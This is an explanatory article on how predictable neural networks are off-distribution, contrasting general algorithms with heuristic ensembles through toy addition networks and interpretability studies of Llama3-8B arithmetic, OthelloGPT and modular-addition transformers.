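# How predictable are neural networks on unfamiliar inputs when they run a general algorithm, and when they run many heuristics?

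## What separates a general algorithm from a collection of heuristics, and what does "predictable" mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to make the network's outputs on a set of examples less wrong. The finished network may add numbers, caption photographs or write code, but training produces no explanation of how it does so, and two networks with the same scores can work quite differently. One may run a single procedure that is right in every case, while another adds up hundreds of narrow rules that together give the right answer on the kinds of cases that came up in training. Users won't notice the difference on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones the two networks can give different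 answers.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, word pieces, numbers), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that update them. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, so the list at the "=" in "47 + 38 =" can hold information about both numbers. The second consists of neurons and works on each position separately. A neuron outputs one number, which is high when its input matches some pattern, and that number scales what the neuron adds to the list. The network's intermediate values, including the lists and the neuron outputs, are called its activations.

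Researchers who study the internals of neural networks look for a circuit, the subset of parts that carries out a given task. They test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means disabling a part, for instance by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and seeing which answers go wrong. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some information from the network's activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty.

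An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same process as the training data, and off-distribution if it comes from a different one (papers call this "out-of-distribution", or OOD). An in-distribution input can still be unseen. If a network was trained on random two-digit sums, another random two-digit sum is in-distribution even if it never appeared in training, while a four-digit sum is off-distribution.

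### Two tests, and a blurry line

A general algorithm is one short procedure that gives the answer for every input in a domain, including inputs absent from training. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give the example of the vertical addition that children learn at school. A heuristic is a narrow rule that helps on some pattern of inputs and contributes nothing, or is wrong, elsewhere. A heuristic ensemble, or "bag of heuristics", adds up the contributions of many such rules. Nikankin and colleagues report finding one in language models and place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorization.

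A general algorithm can be told from a collection of heuristics by the length of the shortest accurate description of the mechanism and by the range of inputs the mechanism gets right. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors, uses the first test. It studies a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and it contrasts a crisp algorithm, which has a short description, with many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board.

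The second test has a formal version. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) study questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They call a comparison rule a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. For example, choosing the quantity with the bigger numeral is a heuristic because it gives the wrong answer for 110 cm and 1.2 m, even though it gives the right one for 3 m and 2 m. An ensemble gives each cue $c_j$ a weight $w_j$ and decides by the weighted sum, $\sum_j w_j c_j$.

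Their own example shows how blurry the line is. Write each quantity as a numeral $r$ times a unit of size $s$. The first is larger exactly when

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) > 0.$$

The first bracket compares only the numerals and the second only the units, so each is a heuristic on its own. Adding them with equal weight gives the correct rule, with no exceptions. A sum of heuristics can therefore be a general algorithm if the pieces and weights are right, and it becomes less like one as the pieces get coarser or the weights move away from their correct values.

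A single network can also contain both kinds of mechanism. Sasaki and colleagues allow that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and the Othello researchers could not rule out a succinct algorithm running alongside the rules they found. So the useful question about a real network is usually how much each mechanism contributes to the answer, and on which inputs.

### Two networks that add

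Suppose two networks have trained on all 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99.

Network A does column addition. It adds the last digits, writes down the units digit, carries a one if the sum is ten or more, and repeats this for each column to the left. That sentence and a table of single-digit sums describe it completely.

Network B has two kinds of rule, and each rule adds one vote to every answer in a set of candidates. The 100 last-digit rules use the final digits of the two numbers. If the numbers end in 7 and 8, every candidate ending in 5 gets a vote. The 324 size rules use 18 bands of five for each number. If the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39, every candidate from 80 to 88 gets a vote. For 47 + 38, B outputs 85, the only candidate with two votes. This method always works because a size rule covers nine consecutive numbers, no two of which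 end in the same digit. B gets all 8,100 sums right with 424 rules, whereas a lookup table would need 8,100 entries.

Now suppose both networks are given 4,738 + 2,645. Network A adds the columns from right to left: 8 + 5 is 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1; 3 + 4 + 1 is 8; 7 + 6 is 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1; and 4 + 2 + 1 is 7. Anyone who knows that A does column addition can work out its answer, 7,383, without running it.

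For B, the last-digit rule for 8 and 5 gives a vote to every candidate ending in 3. What the size rules do is anyone's guess. Nothing about B's behaviour on two-digit numbers settles whether "between 45 and 49" fires on 4,738. That depends on how training happened to wire the rule:

| How the size rules treat a longer number | Band for 4,738 | Band for 2,645 | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use its first two digits | 45–49 | 25–29 | 73 |
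| They use its last two digits | 35–39 | 45–49 | 83 |
| The top band has no upper limit | 95–99 | 95–99 | 193 |
| No size rule fires | none | none | an 18-way tie between 23, 33, … 193 |

All four versions of B give the same answer to every two-digit sum. An observer who knows every rule in B's ensemble might still be unable to predict the output without knowing which rules fire.

The example idealizes both networks. A is the ideal procedure, but researchers have to measure whether a trained network's version keeps working on numbers longer than those in its training data. B's size rules are probably more regular than learned rules would be. One line of code could generate them all, and if the network contained that line, with no limit on the bands, B would be an odd but perfectly general way to add. The example still shows that the description-length test has to apply to the mechanism, because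 "it adds" is a short and accurate description of what both networks do on two-digit sums.

### Three senses of "predictable"

A network can be called predictable on some input if an observer knows whether the output will be right, what the output will be, or how bad a failure could get. An observer can know some of these without knowing the others. For example, B's candidates stop at 198, so someone who knows that much can be certain that B will get 4,738 + 2,645 wrong. They can also say that the error will be between 7,185 and 7,363, but not what the answer will be. B is useless on four-digit sums but highly predictable in two of the three senses. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because failing can itself be predictable.

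*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is mainly concerned with knowing whether a system's output will be right, and it proposes a research field around forecasting indicators such as performance and safety. Forecasting everything a system does is often impractical, and partly beside the point, because people want AI systems to produce things they could not have produced themselves. The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. Success is quite predictable from how winding the road is for one system, and from fog for another. Predicting success takes both variables for two more, and the last two show no simple pattern and may have none at all. Knowing which system is driving would therefore help a passenger a good deal in predicting how a trip through foggy mountains will go, while knowing the average would not.

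A person can also predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but still confidently expects to arrive. The visitor expects this because they know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the roads. If the friend doesn't want them to catch the flight, the same skill will take them somewhere else.

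### Predictable to whom

In practice, a network is predictable to the extent that a particular observer can foresee its outputs from what they know. In principle, every network is predictable, because anyone with the weights and the input can compute the output, apart from any randomness the developers add on purpose. But this is little help before deployment, because the inputs that matter haven't arrived yet and there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

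An observer who knows B's rules and wiring can work out that it will answer 83, while one who has only A's test scores can't predict what A will do with a four-digit sum, because B could have produced the same scores. A is therefore easier to predict only for an observer who knows that it is A. People who call algorithms "more predictable" often conflate how general a mechanism is with how well the observer knows it.

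Predicting a general algorithm does require less knowledge. One short description of A covers sums of any length, while predicting B equally well takes 424 rules and the details of what each does outside its range. A large network could require far more. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, notes in *Competing with sampling* that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. It therefore wants explanations that another algorithm can use without a human having to read them.

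Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also argue, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, that people only ever observe a small sample of a system's behaviour, and that a good explanation compactly predicts the rest. Their example is a child who looks at two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, and judges whether both pairs show the same relation (both matching, or both different). If the child is using a general procedure, it should work on arrows too. If the child fails on arrows, the first test didn't measure the ability it seemed to measure. They add that the system has to feed the new input into the old procedure. The same condition applies to Network A, because even a flawless column-addition circuit can't help with a four-digit sum that never reaches it.

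### Why good test scores leave the mechanism open

Developers normally test a network on held-out examples, which they set aside from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good score on such a test guarantees good average performance on future data from that source. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many different networks with equally good held-out scores. If developers select on the score alone, their choice among those networks is arbitrary.

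To find out how often this happens, they took realistic systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records and varied only choices that ought not to matter, such as the seed, the random number that fixes a network's starting weights or the order of its data. Held-out scores stayed level, but scores on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, differed between copies in every application they tried. Misleading training data alone would not explain this variation, because it should have given every copy the same defect.

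This happens because, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, the training objective does not constrain behaviour outside the training distribution. Network A and all four versions of B have zero training error, and no number of additional two-digit sums will distinguish them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that evaluators should examine mechanisms as well as outputs, because two models can behave identically even when one is robust and the other brittle. They also think current methods for examining mechanisms often fall short of the standard that such evaluation would need.

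Off-distribution tests do help, but only for the particular shift they test. A single four-digit sum is enough to expose B. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) observes that most studies use one off-distribution test set per task, and that a pass on one gives no a priori reason to expect a pass on another. It compared several test sets during a training run and found no clear trend. B would pass a test made of two-digit sums from shop receipts, which is off-distribution in the strict sense, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about how B handles longer numbers.

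### The claim that heuristics are all there is

The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* disputes that a general algorithm and a collection of heuristics are alternatives. Its "Heuristics Hypothesis" has two parts. "All there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of whatever neural networks compute, and that networks generalize by combining learned heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. On this view, networks may well search and plan, but they do so using heuristics. "All you need" means that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The author is less sure of the second part and presents the hypothesis as a strong claim worth stating even if it turns out to be false.

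The obvious objection is that the hypothesis rules out very little, and the author concedes most of this. Almost anything can be decomposed into enough heuristics, so the hypothesis is consistent with every forecast of how future systems will behave. The author also warns that the evidence may be skewed, since simple rules are the easiest for researchers to find. Their fallback is a narrower claim, that humans will be able to understand the decompositions. That claim could at least prove false, but it doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a person can easily understand one logic gate in a computer without understanding a few billion of them wired together. A version that limited how many other rules each rule may draw on, for example, would rule out more.

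Another problem is the essay's definition of a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function", with lookups and if-then statements as examples. By that definition, Network A is also a bag of heuristics, because it looks up single-digit sums and carries if the total reaches ten. The definition specifies how simple the parts are, but not how much of the domain they cover together. So the Heuristics Hypothesis could be entirely true, and A would still answer 7,383 while B answered 73, 83 or 193. The essay includes a similar concession, that a list of the heuristics behind one output need not reveal what the network would do with a different input.

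## How does a collection of heuristics get answers right, and where does it go wrong?

Network B is invented, but Nikankin and colleagues found something like it in Llama3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They gave the model bare arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =" and traced how it gets to 158. The model's rules are messier than B's. They overlap, some affect the answer more than others, and some don't fire when they should. When neither number is above 300, the model still gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right.

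### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

Llama3-8B reads any whole number below 1,000 as a single token. The question is therefore four tokens long ("226", "−", "68", "="), and the model has to produce "158" all at once instead of digit by digit. In its last step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score is the most likely output.

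To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers swapped activations between questions. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one part's output with its output on an unrelated question such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. A few attention units copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the "=". Neurons at that position build up the answer, starting from about the middle of the network's 32 layers. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance across the four operations, by a measure based on the right answer's score.

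For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, are enough to get the answers right. This is a total of about 3,200 neurons per operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons that are important for one operation are not important for another.

One of these neurons, in layer 24, fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons fire when the first number is even, when a number leaves a certain remainder, or when its digits fit a pattern such as "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place". Some respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising any answer's score.

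As with Network B's votes, no single rule has to pick out the answer. Each adds a little to the scores of the numbers it favours, and 158 collects the most. Leaving out the rest of the network, the score of an answer $r$ to a question $x$ is roughly

$$s_r(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, v_{n,r},$$

where $a_n(x)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ fires on the question, and $v_{n,r}$ is how much it then adds to the score of $r$.

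The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic, although a match could be partial. If a heuristic applied to 1,000 questions, they took the 1,000 questions on which the neuron contributed most and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. A neuron could therefore get the label "results from 150 to 180" even if 40% of the questions it contributed most to had results outside that range. The researchers drew up the types by hand, from patterns people can recognize, and found no clear pattern in the remaining neurons.

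Ablations gave better evidence that the model depends on these rules. In one experiment, the researchers disabled every neuron of one heuristic type and tested the model on 100 questions that the heuristic applies to and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the first group, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29%, and accuracy on the second group fell less. Accuracy on the first group didn't fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer, and because some of the disabled neurons hadn't been firing on every question they should have.

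In another experiment, they identified the heuristics that apply to a single question and disabled the neurons that fit those heuristics best. This did far more damage than disabling the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that don't apply. They repeated the test on Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published copies saved during training. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage they examined. The heuristics had built up gradually, and the researchers saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

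So a person with the list of rules can predict quite well which neurons the model's answer to a question depends on, but that doesn't mean they can predict whether the answer will be right.

### Wrong answers have more matching rules, not fewer

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the model's mistakes. Too few rules might apply to some questions, or enough rules might apply but together raise the right answer's score too little, either because some fail to fire or because their contributions are too small. The researchers compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong.

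The first explanation failed because the questions with wrong answers had, on average, more matching heuristic neurons than the questions with right answers. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the right answer's score, and found that this total was slightly higher, on average, for the questions the model got right. They concluded that the model mostly fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly, rather than because it lacks heuristics.

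This is bad news for anyone hoping to foresee errors from a list of rules. The natural guess is that a model will fail where few rules apply, and in this sample that guess pointed the wrong way. What decides the outcome is the margin between the right answer $r$ and its strongest rival $r'$:

$$s_r(x) - s_{r'}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\,(v_{n,r} - v_{n,r'}).$$

A label such as "fires when the first number is even" gives a rough idea of when $a_n(x)$ is large, but not how large it is on a particular question. When the sum has thousands of small terms, errors in estimating them can easily flip its sign. Running the model on the question would give the exact values, but it would also give the answer, so this wouldn't be a prediction.

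Some of this evidence is weak. It covers only 100 questions, the difference in total push was slight, and the researchers measured the push towards the right answer but not towards its rivals. That omission might explain the odd result about rule counts, since a rule that applies to a question usually favours many wrong answers along with the right one. The questions were also all ordinary ones about fairly small numbers. Llama3-8B makes scattered mistakes even on these familiar inputs, unlike Network B, which was perfect on two-digit sums. The experiments left out sums too large for one token, so they don't show what the rules do on those sums.

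### Othello, where the rules nearly suffice

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The network in the 2024 Othello study has eight layers and 25 million weights. Its input is a list of moves (such as C3, C4, D5) from games of random legal play, and it predicts which moves are legal next. The input doesn't include the state of the board, but a probe can read from the network's activations whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent.

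The research note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of the rules that produce this internal board. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in the second layer fires and shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". If B4 is empty, a neuron in the first layer blocks the second-layer neuron. The note argues that this rule operates across all games. But the rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the same arrangement one row down would need other neurons. The note also suggests that the network builds its whole board from many small circuits like this one, but only as a natural hypothesis.

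The A4 rule also sometimes fires when it shouldn't, because it checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them. When that happened, the network still got the state of those squares right, but it took more layers to do so. From looking at individual games, the researchers had the impression that rules often cancel each other in this way.

Later layers turn the board into a list of legal moves. There are 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one particular move almost perfectly, and those in just three layers cover about 75% of the patterns. Disabling one in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Disabling one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons normally make their moves less likely. Other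 neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game.

Together, these heuristics predict legal moves very accurately: the network's top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. A short program that followed the rules of Othello would never choose an illegal move. The researchers suggested that the errors might come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but they left this for later work, so we don't know whether anyone could predict which positions those are.

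Othello is an easy case for heuristics because the board is finite, so a network with enough neurons can have a rule for every pattern on every square. Nikankin and colleagues contrast board games, where heuristics could be enough, with arithmetic, where no heuristic is likely to hold for every possible result.

Readers of the Othello study objected that the network's architecture may not allow anything more algorithmic. The obvious procedure is to replay the game, updating the board after each move, but that can take up to 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, which the early layers can't access at the next move. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a collection of unrelated local checks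 if it ran in parallel on a chip, even though a few lines of code had generated all of them.

These are good explanations of why the network has local rules, but they don't show that the rules are regular enough to predict from. If one short description generates every copy of a rule, a person who understands the A4 rule also understands its counterparts on the rest of the board. But if training formed each copy separately, each can have its own gaps, and an observer has to check them one by one. The Othello study didn't establish which is true.

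Later work suggests that no list of if-then rules would fully describe the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) to describe neurons. Many neurons followed compact logical rules, and interfering with those neurons changed the network's predictions as expected. But the paper also found computation that is more continuous and spread over many neurons.

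### A heuristic that forecasts errors

Some heuristics let an observer predict which inputs a model is likely to get wrong. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found one such heuristic for addition in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small language models that write numbers one digit at a time, from left to right. This order makes addition harder because carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model has to account for any carry from the columns it hasn't written yet.

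Take $k$ numbers and count columns from the right, starting at zero. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that arrives there, with $c_0 = 0$. The digit of the answer in that column, and the carry passed to the next one, are

$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means rounding down. The first digit of a three-digit answer therefore depends on $c_2$, which depends on $t_1$ and $c_1$, and $c_1$ depends on the units column. An exact method has to go all the way to the right-hand end.

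The heuristic goes only one column to the right. It uses $t_1$ and ignores the units, so all it has on $c_1$ is that it lies between 0 and some maximum $c_{\max}$, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four numbers. This leaves two candidates for the carry:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t_1}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t_1 + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

If they agree, the first digit comes out right. If they differ, the heuristic picks one at random.

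For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. The candidates for the carry are $\lfloor 13/10 \rfloor = 1$ and $\lfloor 14/10 \rfloor = 1$. They are equal, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct (the answer is 440).

For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. The carry into the hundreds column could be $\lfloor 9/10 \rfloor = 0$ or $\lfloor 10/10 \rfloor = 1$, so the first digit could be 3 or 4. The correct answer is 402, because 7 + 5 produces a carry that passes through the tens column. The heuristic can't detect this carry, so it gets the first digit wrong half the time in cases like this.

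For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the candidates for the carry into the hundreds column are $\lfloor 28/10 \rfloor = 2$ and $\lfloor 31/10 \rfloor = 3$. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the first digit could be 8 or 9. The correct answer is 901.

With two numbers, only a tens sum of 9 is ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues weight the 19 possible sums (0 to 18) equally and count the ambiguous one as half right, which gives an expected accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4%. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible sums are ambiguous, which gives 88%. But the sums aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, while only one pair adds up to 18. If the digits are uniformly random, so is the last digit of the tens sum $t_1$. The case is ambiguous exactly when that last digit is one of the top $c_{\max}$ digits (9 for two numbers, and 7, 8 or 9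 for four). So 10% of two-number sums and 30% of four-number sums are ambiguous, and the heuristic should get the first digit right 95% and 85% of the time.

| First digit correct | Forecast, all digit sums equally likely | Forecast, random digits | Gemma-7B, without and with a solved example | Mistral-7B, without and with a solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 97.4% | 95% | 97.1%, 98.0% | 94.6%, 97.5% |
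| Four numbers | 88% | 85% | 83.4%, 90.7% | 79.2%, 81.4% |

The published 97.4% fits the two-number results very well, but this is partly luck, because two errors in the estimate roughly cancel. The equal weighting makes ambiguous cases, where the tens digits add up to 9, about half as common as they really are, while the coin flip makes the models look worse at those cases than they really are. On sets of 100 questions for different carry situations, both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when the tens digits didn't add up to 9. When they did, Gemma was right 81% of the time if a carry came through and 86% if none did, and Mistral was right 77% and 71% of the time. These scores are lower, as the heuristic predicts, but well above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

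The heuristic is therefore more useful for predicting where errors will occur than how many there will be. It also limits their size. A model that picks the wrong carry in 147 + 255 but gets the other digits right will answer 302, which is off by exactly 100. Someone who knows only the question and this rule can predict whether the model is at risk of an error, what the two likely answers are, and how large the likely error is. Making these predictions doesn't require inspecting neurons, although the researchers did use probes to arrive at the hypothesis. While the models were writing the first digit, a probe could read the answer's tens digit from their activations much better than its units digit.

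The rule also held for a model that writes numbers differently. Llama-3-8B produces three digits at once, and it had no trouble with the ambiguous three-digit sums. Baeumel and colleagues expected the problem to return in six-digit sums, where the model has to write the first three digits before it starts on the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, the hundreds digits add to 9 and a carry passes through them into the thousands. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such cases.

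With eight or more numbers, the models did somewhat worse than the lookahead rule predicts. The researchers didn't test whether larger models look further ahead. The models are small and dated, and they had to answer without writing out any working.

### Are the heuristics pieces of column addition?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether "bag of heuristics" accurately describes how language models do arithmetic. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the process is much more orderly. They looked for neurons in Llama3-8B and other models that respond to the digits in a single column, and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds.

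Then they transplanted activations from one sum to another. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578, and 261 + 512 with 773. When they inserted the units group's activations from the second sum into the first, the output became 573, with only the last digit changed. Across 200 pairs of sums, these swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger Llama3-70B (24%, 15% and 33.5%). So the groups control separate digits, but a swap often fails to change the answer as intended.

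They suggest that the two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that fires for results from 900 to 999 is detecting a 9 in the hundreds place, and they found one in the hundreds group. The units group included a neuron that detects even results. On this view, many of the heuristics are parts of digit-by-digit addition, and they looked unrelated because Nikankin's group had plotted them against whole numbers rather than individual digits.

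This is plausible for some heuristics but can't be true of all of them. Nikankin's group catalogued heuristics that depend on remainders, and whether a number is divisible by 7 or 9 can't be determined from any single digit. The digit groups also take up about 60% of the neurons in a layer, while the heuristic account needs 1.5%. The evidence for the digit account comes from a small, informal look at the neurons that respond most strongly to digits.

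The bigger gap is the carry, since the main experiments used only sums without carries. In a follow-up, the researchers inserted the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The output shifted mainly towards 572, with a new units digit and no carry, and much less towards 582. They infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. Without a carry, a set of independent columns is not yet an algorithm for addition and is closer to Network B, whose last-digit rules and size rules also worked side by side. Baeumel and colleagues mention a similar finding by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one pathway estimates the size of the answer and another computes its exact last digit.

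There is evidence that models represent carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports that by layer 19 of 32, probes on a version of Llama3-8B could tell almost perfectly whether each column of a three-digit sum produced a carry. Yan takes this as a sign of structured computation, though not necessarily of the method people use. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and the model may have computed the carry from heuristics. Yan also cites tests that point towards heuristics, in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

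*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extends the heuristic account by testing three Llama models on the same calculations written as plain sums, Python code and word problems. A common set of heuristic neurons served all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. So heuristics needn't be tied to the wording of a question. However, on average only about 31% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B fell into exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats, so a neuron's label in one format may not apply in another.

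A third position, from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, is that the model follows something like the right procedure but is imprecise about the carry. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes one digit at a time, as it added three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then, in effect, rounds it down. To calculate this quantity for a given column, take the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, add the digit sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on:

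$$\Phi = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \cdots$$

The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly off, the carry doesn't change when $\Phi$ is 1.5, but it can easily change when $\Phi$ is 0.98 or 1.02. Qwen3-4B's errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to $\Phi$ accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

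The noise model and the lookahead rule predict different error rates for some of the earlier examples. For the hundreds column of 147 + 293, $\Phi$ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is far enough from a whole number to be safe. For 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and for the four-number sum it is 2.8 + 0.21 = 3.01, both very close to a whole number. If the noise were the same as in Qwen3-4B, the chance of a wrong carry would be close to zero for the first sum, about 34% for the second and about 42% for the third. The lookahead rule gives 50% for both the second and the third. It also gives 50% for 190 + 200, where $\Phi$ is 0.90 and the noise model gives only about 2%.

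To locate the weakness, Wen and colleagues also used probes to read the digit sum and the carry from the model's activations. Combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the digit sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. The model is therefore better at adding the digits in a column than at estimating the carry into it. They studied almost only addition, and mostly the network's last layer, so the neurons that produce the carry estimate could still be a bag of heuristics.

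That may not matter much for predicting errors. An observer can calculate $\Phi$ from the question alone and use it to tell which sums the network is more likely to get wrong. The catalogue of 3,200 neurons describes the mechanism in far more detail, but nobody has yet used it to make such predictions.

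## How far does a learned general algorithm carry beyond its training data?

Network A's algorithm can, on paper, add numbers of any length. But a trained network also has to represent its inputs, pass signals between its parts and turn the result into an output, and each of these steps may work only for inputs like those in training. A learned algorithm therefore has both a domain, the inputs for which the procedure gives the right answer on paper, and a working range, the inputs for which the particular network can carry it out. Researchers have analyzed the internals of a few networks thoroughly enough to compare the two.

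### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number $p$, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p = 113$ and worked out the whole algorithm the networks use, which places each number on a circle and adds by rotation.

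A number $a$ becomes the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, called a frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two numbers using the identities

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

It then gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

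For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, $\omega$ is 30°. The 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and the 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60°, or 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.87, and candidate 8, directly opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998 at the lowest frequency, almost as high as the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Different wrong answers come close at different frequencies, so the right answer's lead grows as the scores are added.

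The formula works for any whole numbers, but the network can only take inputs from a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. In a typical experiment, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used about 3,830 pairs for training and the other 8,939 for testing. The test pairs are unseen but still in-distribution, because they are a random sample of the same table. The formula can also handle 200, which has the same angle as 87, but the network has learned entries only for the numbers 0 to 112, so its behaviour on 200 is undefined rather than wrong. An auditor can predict this network without understanding the algorithm, because running all 12,769 sums is easy.

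*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often get the whole table right with a second method, which it calls the Pizza algorithm. It calls the rotation method the Clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average of 8 o'clock and 6 o'clock points towards 7, and doubling that angle gives 2. For 9 + 3, the average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. The strength of the Pizza signal therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike that of the Clock signal. Networks switched sharply between the two methods as width and attention strength varied, and many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

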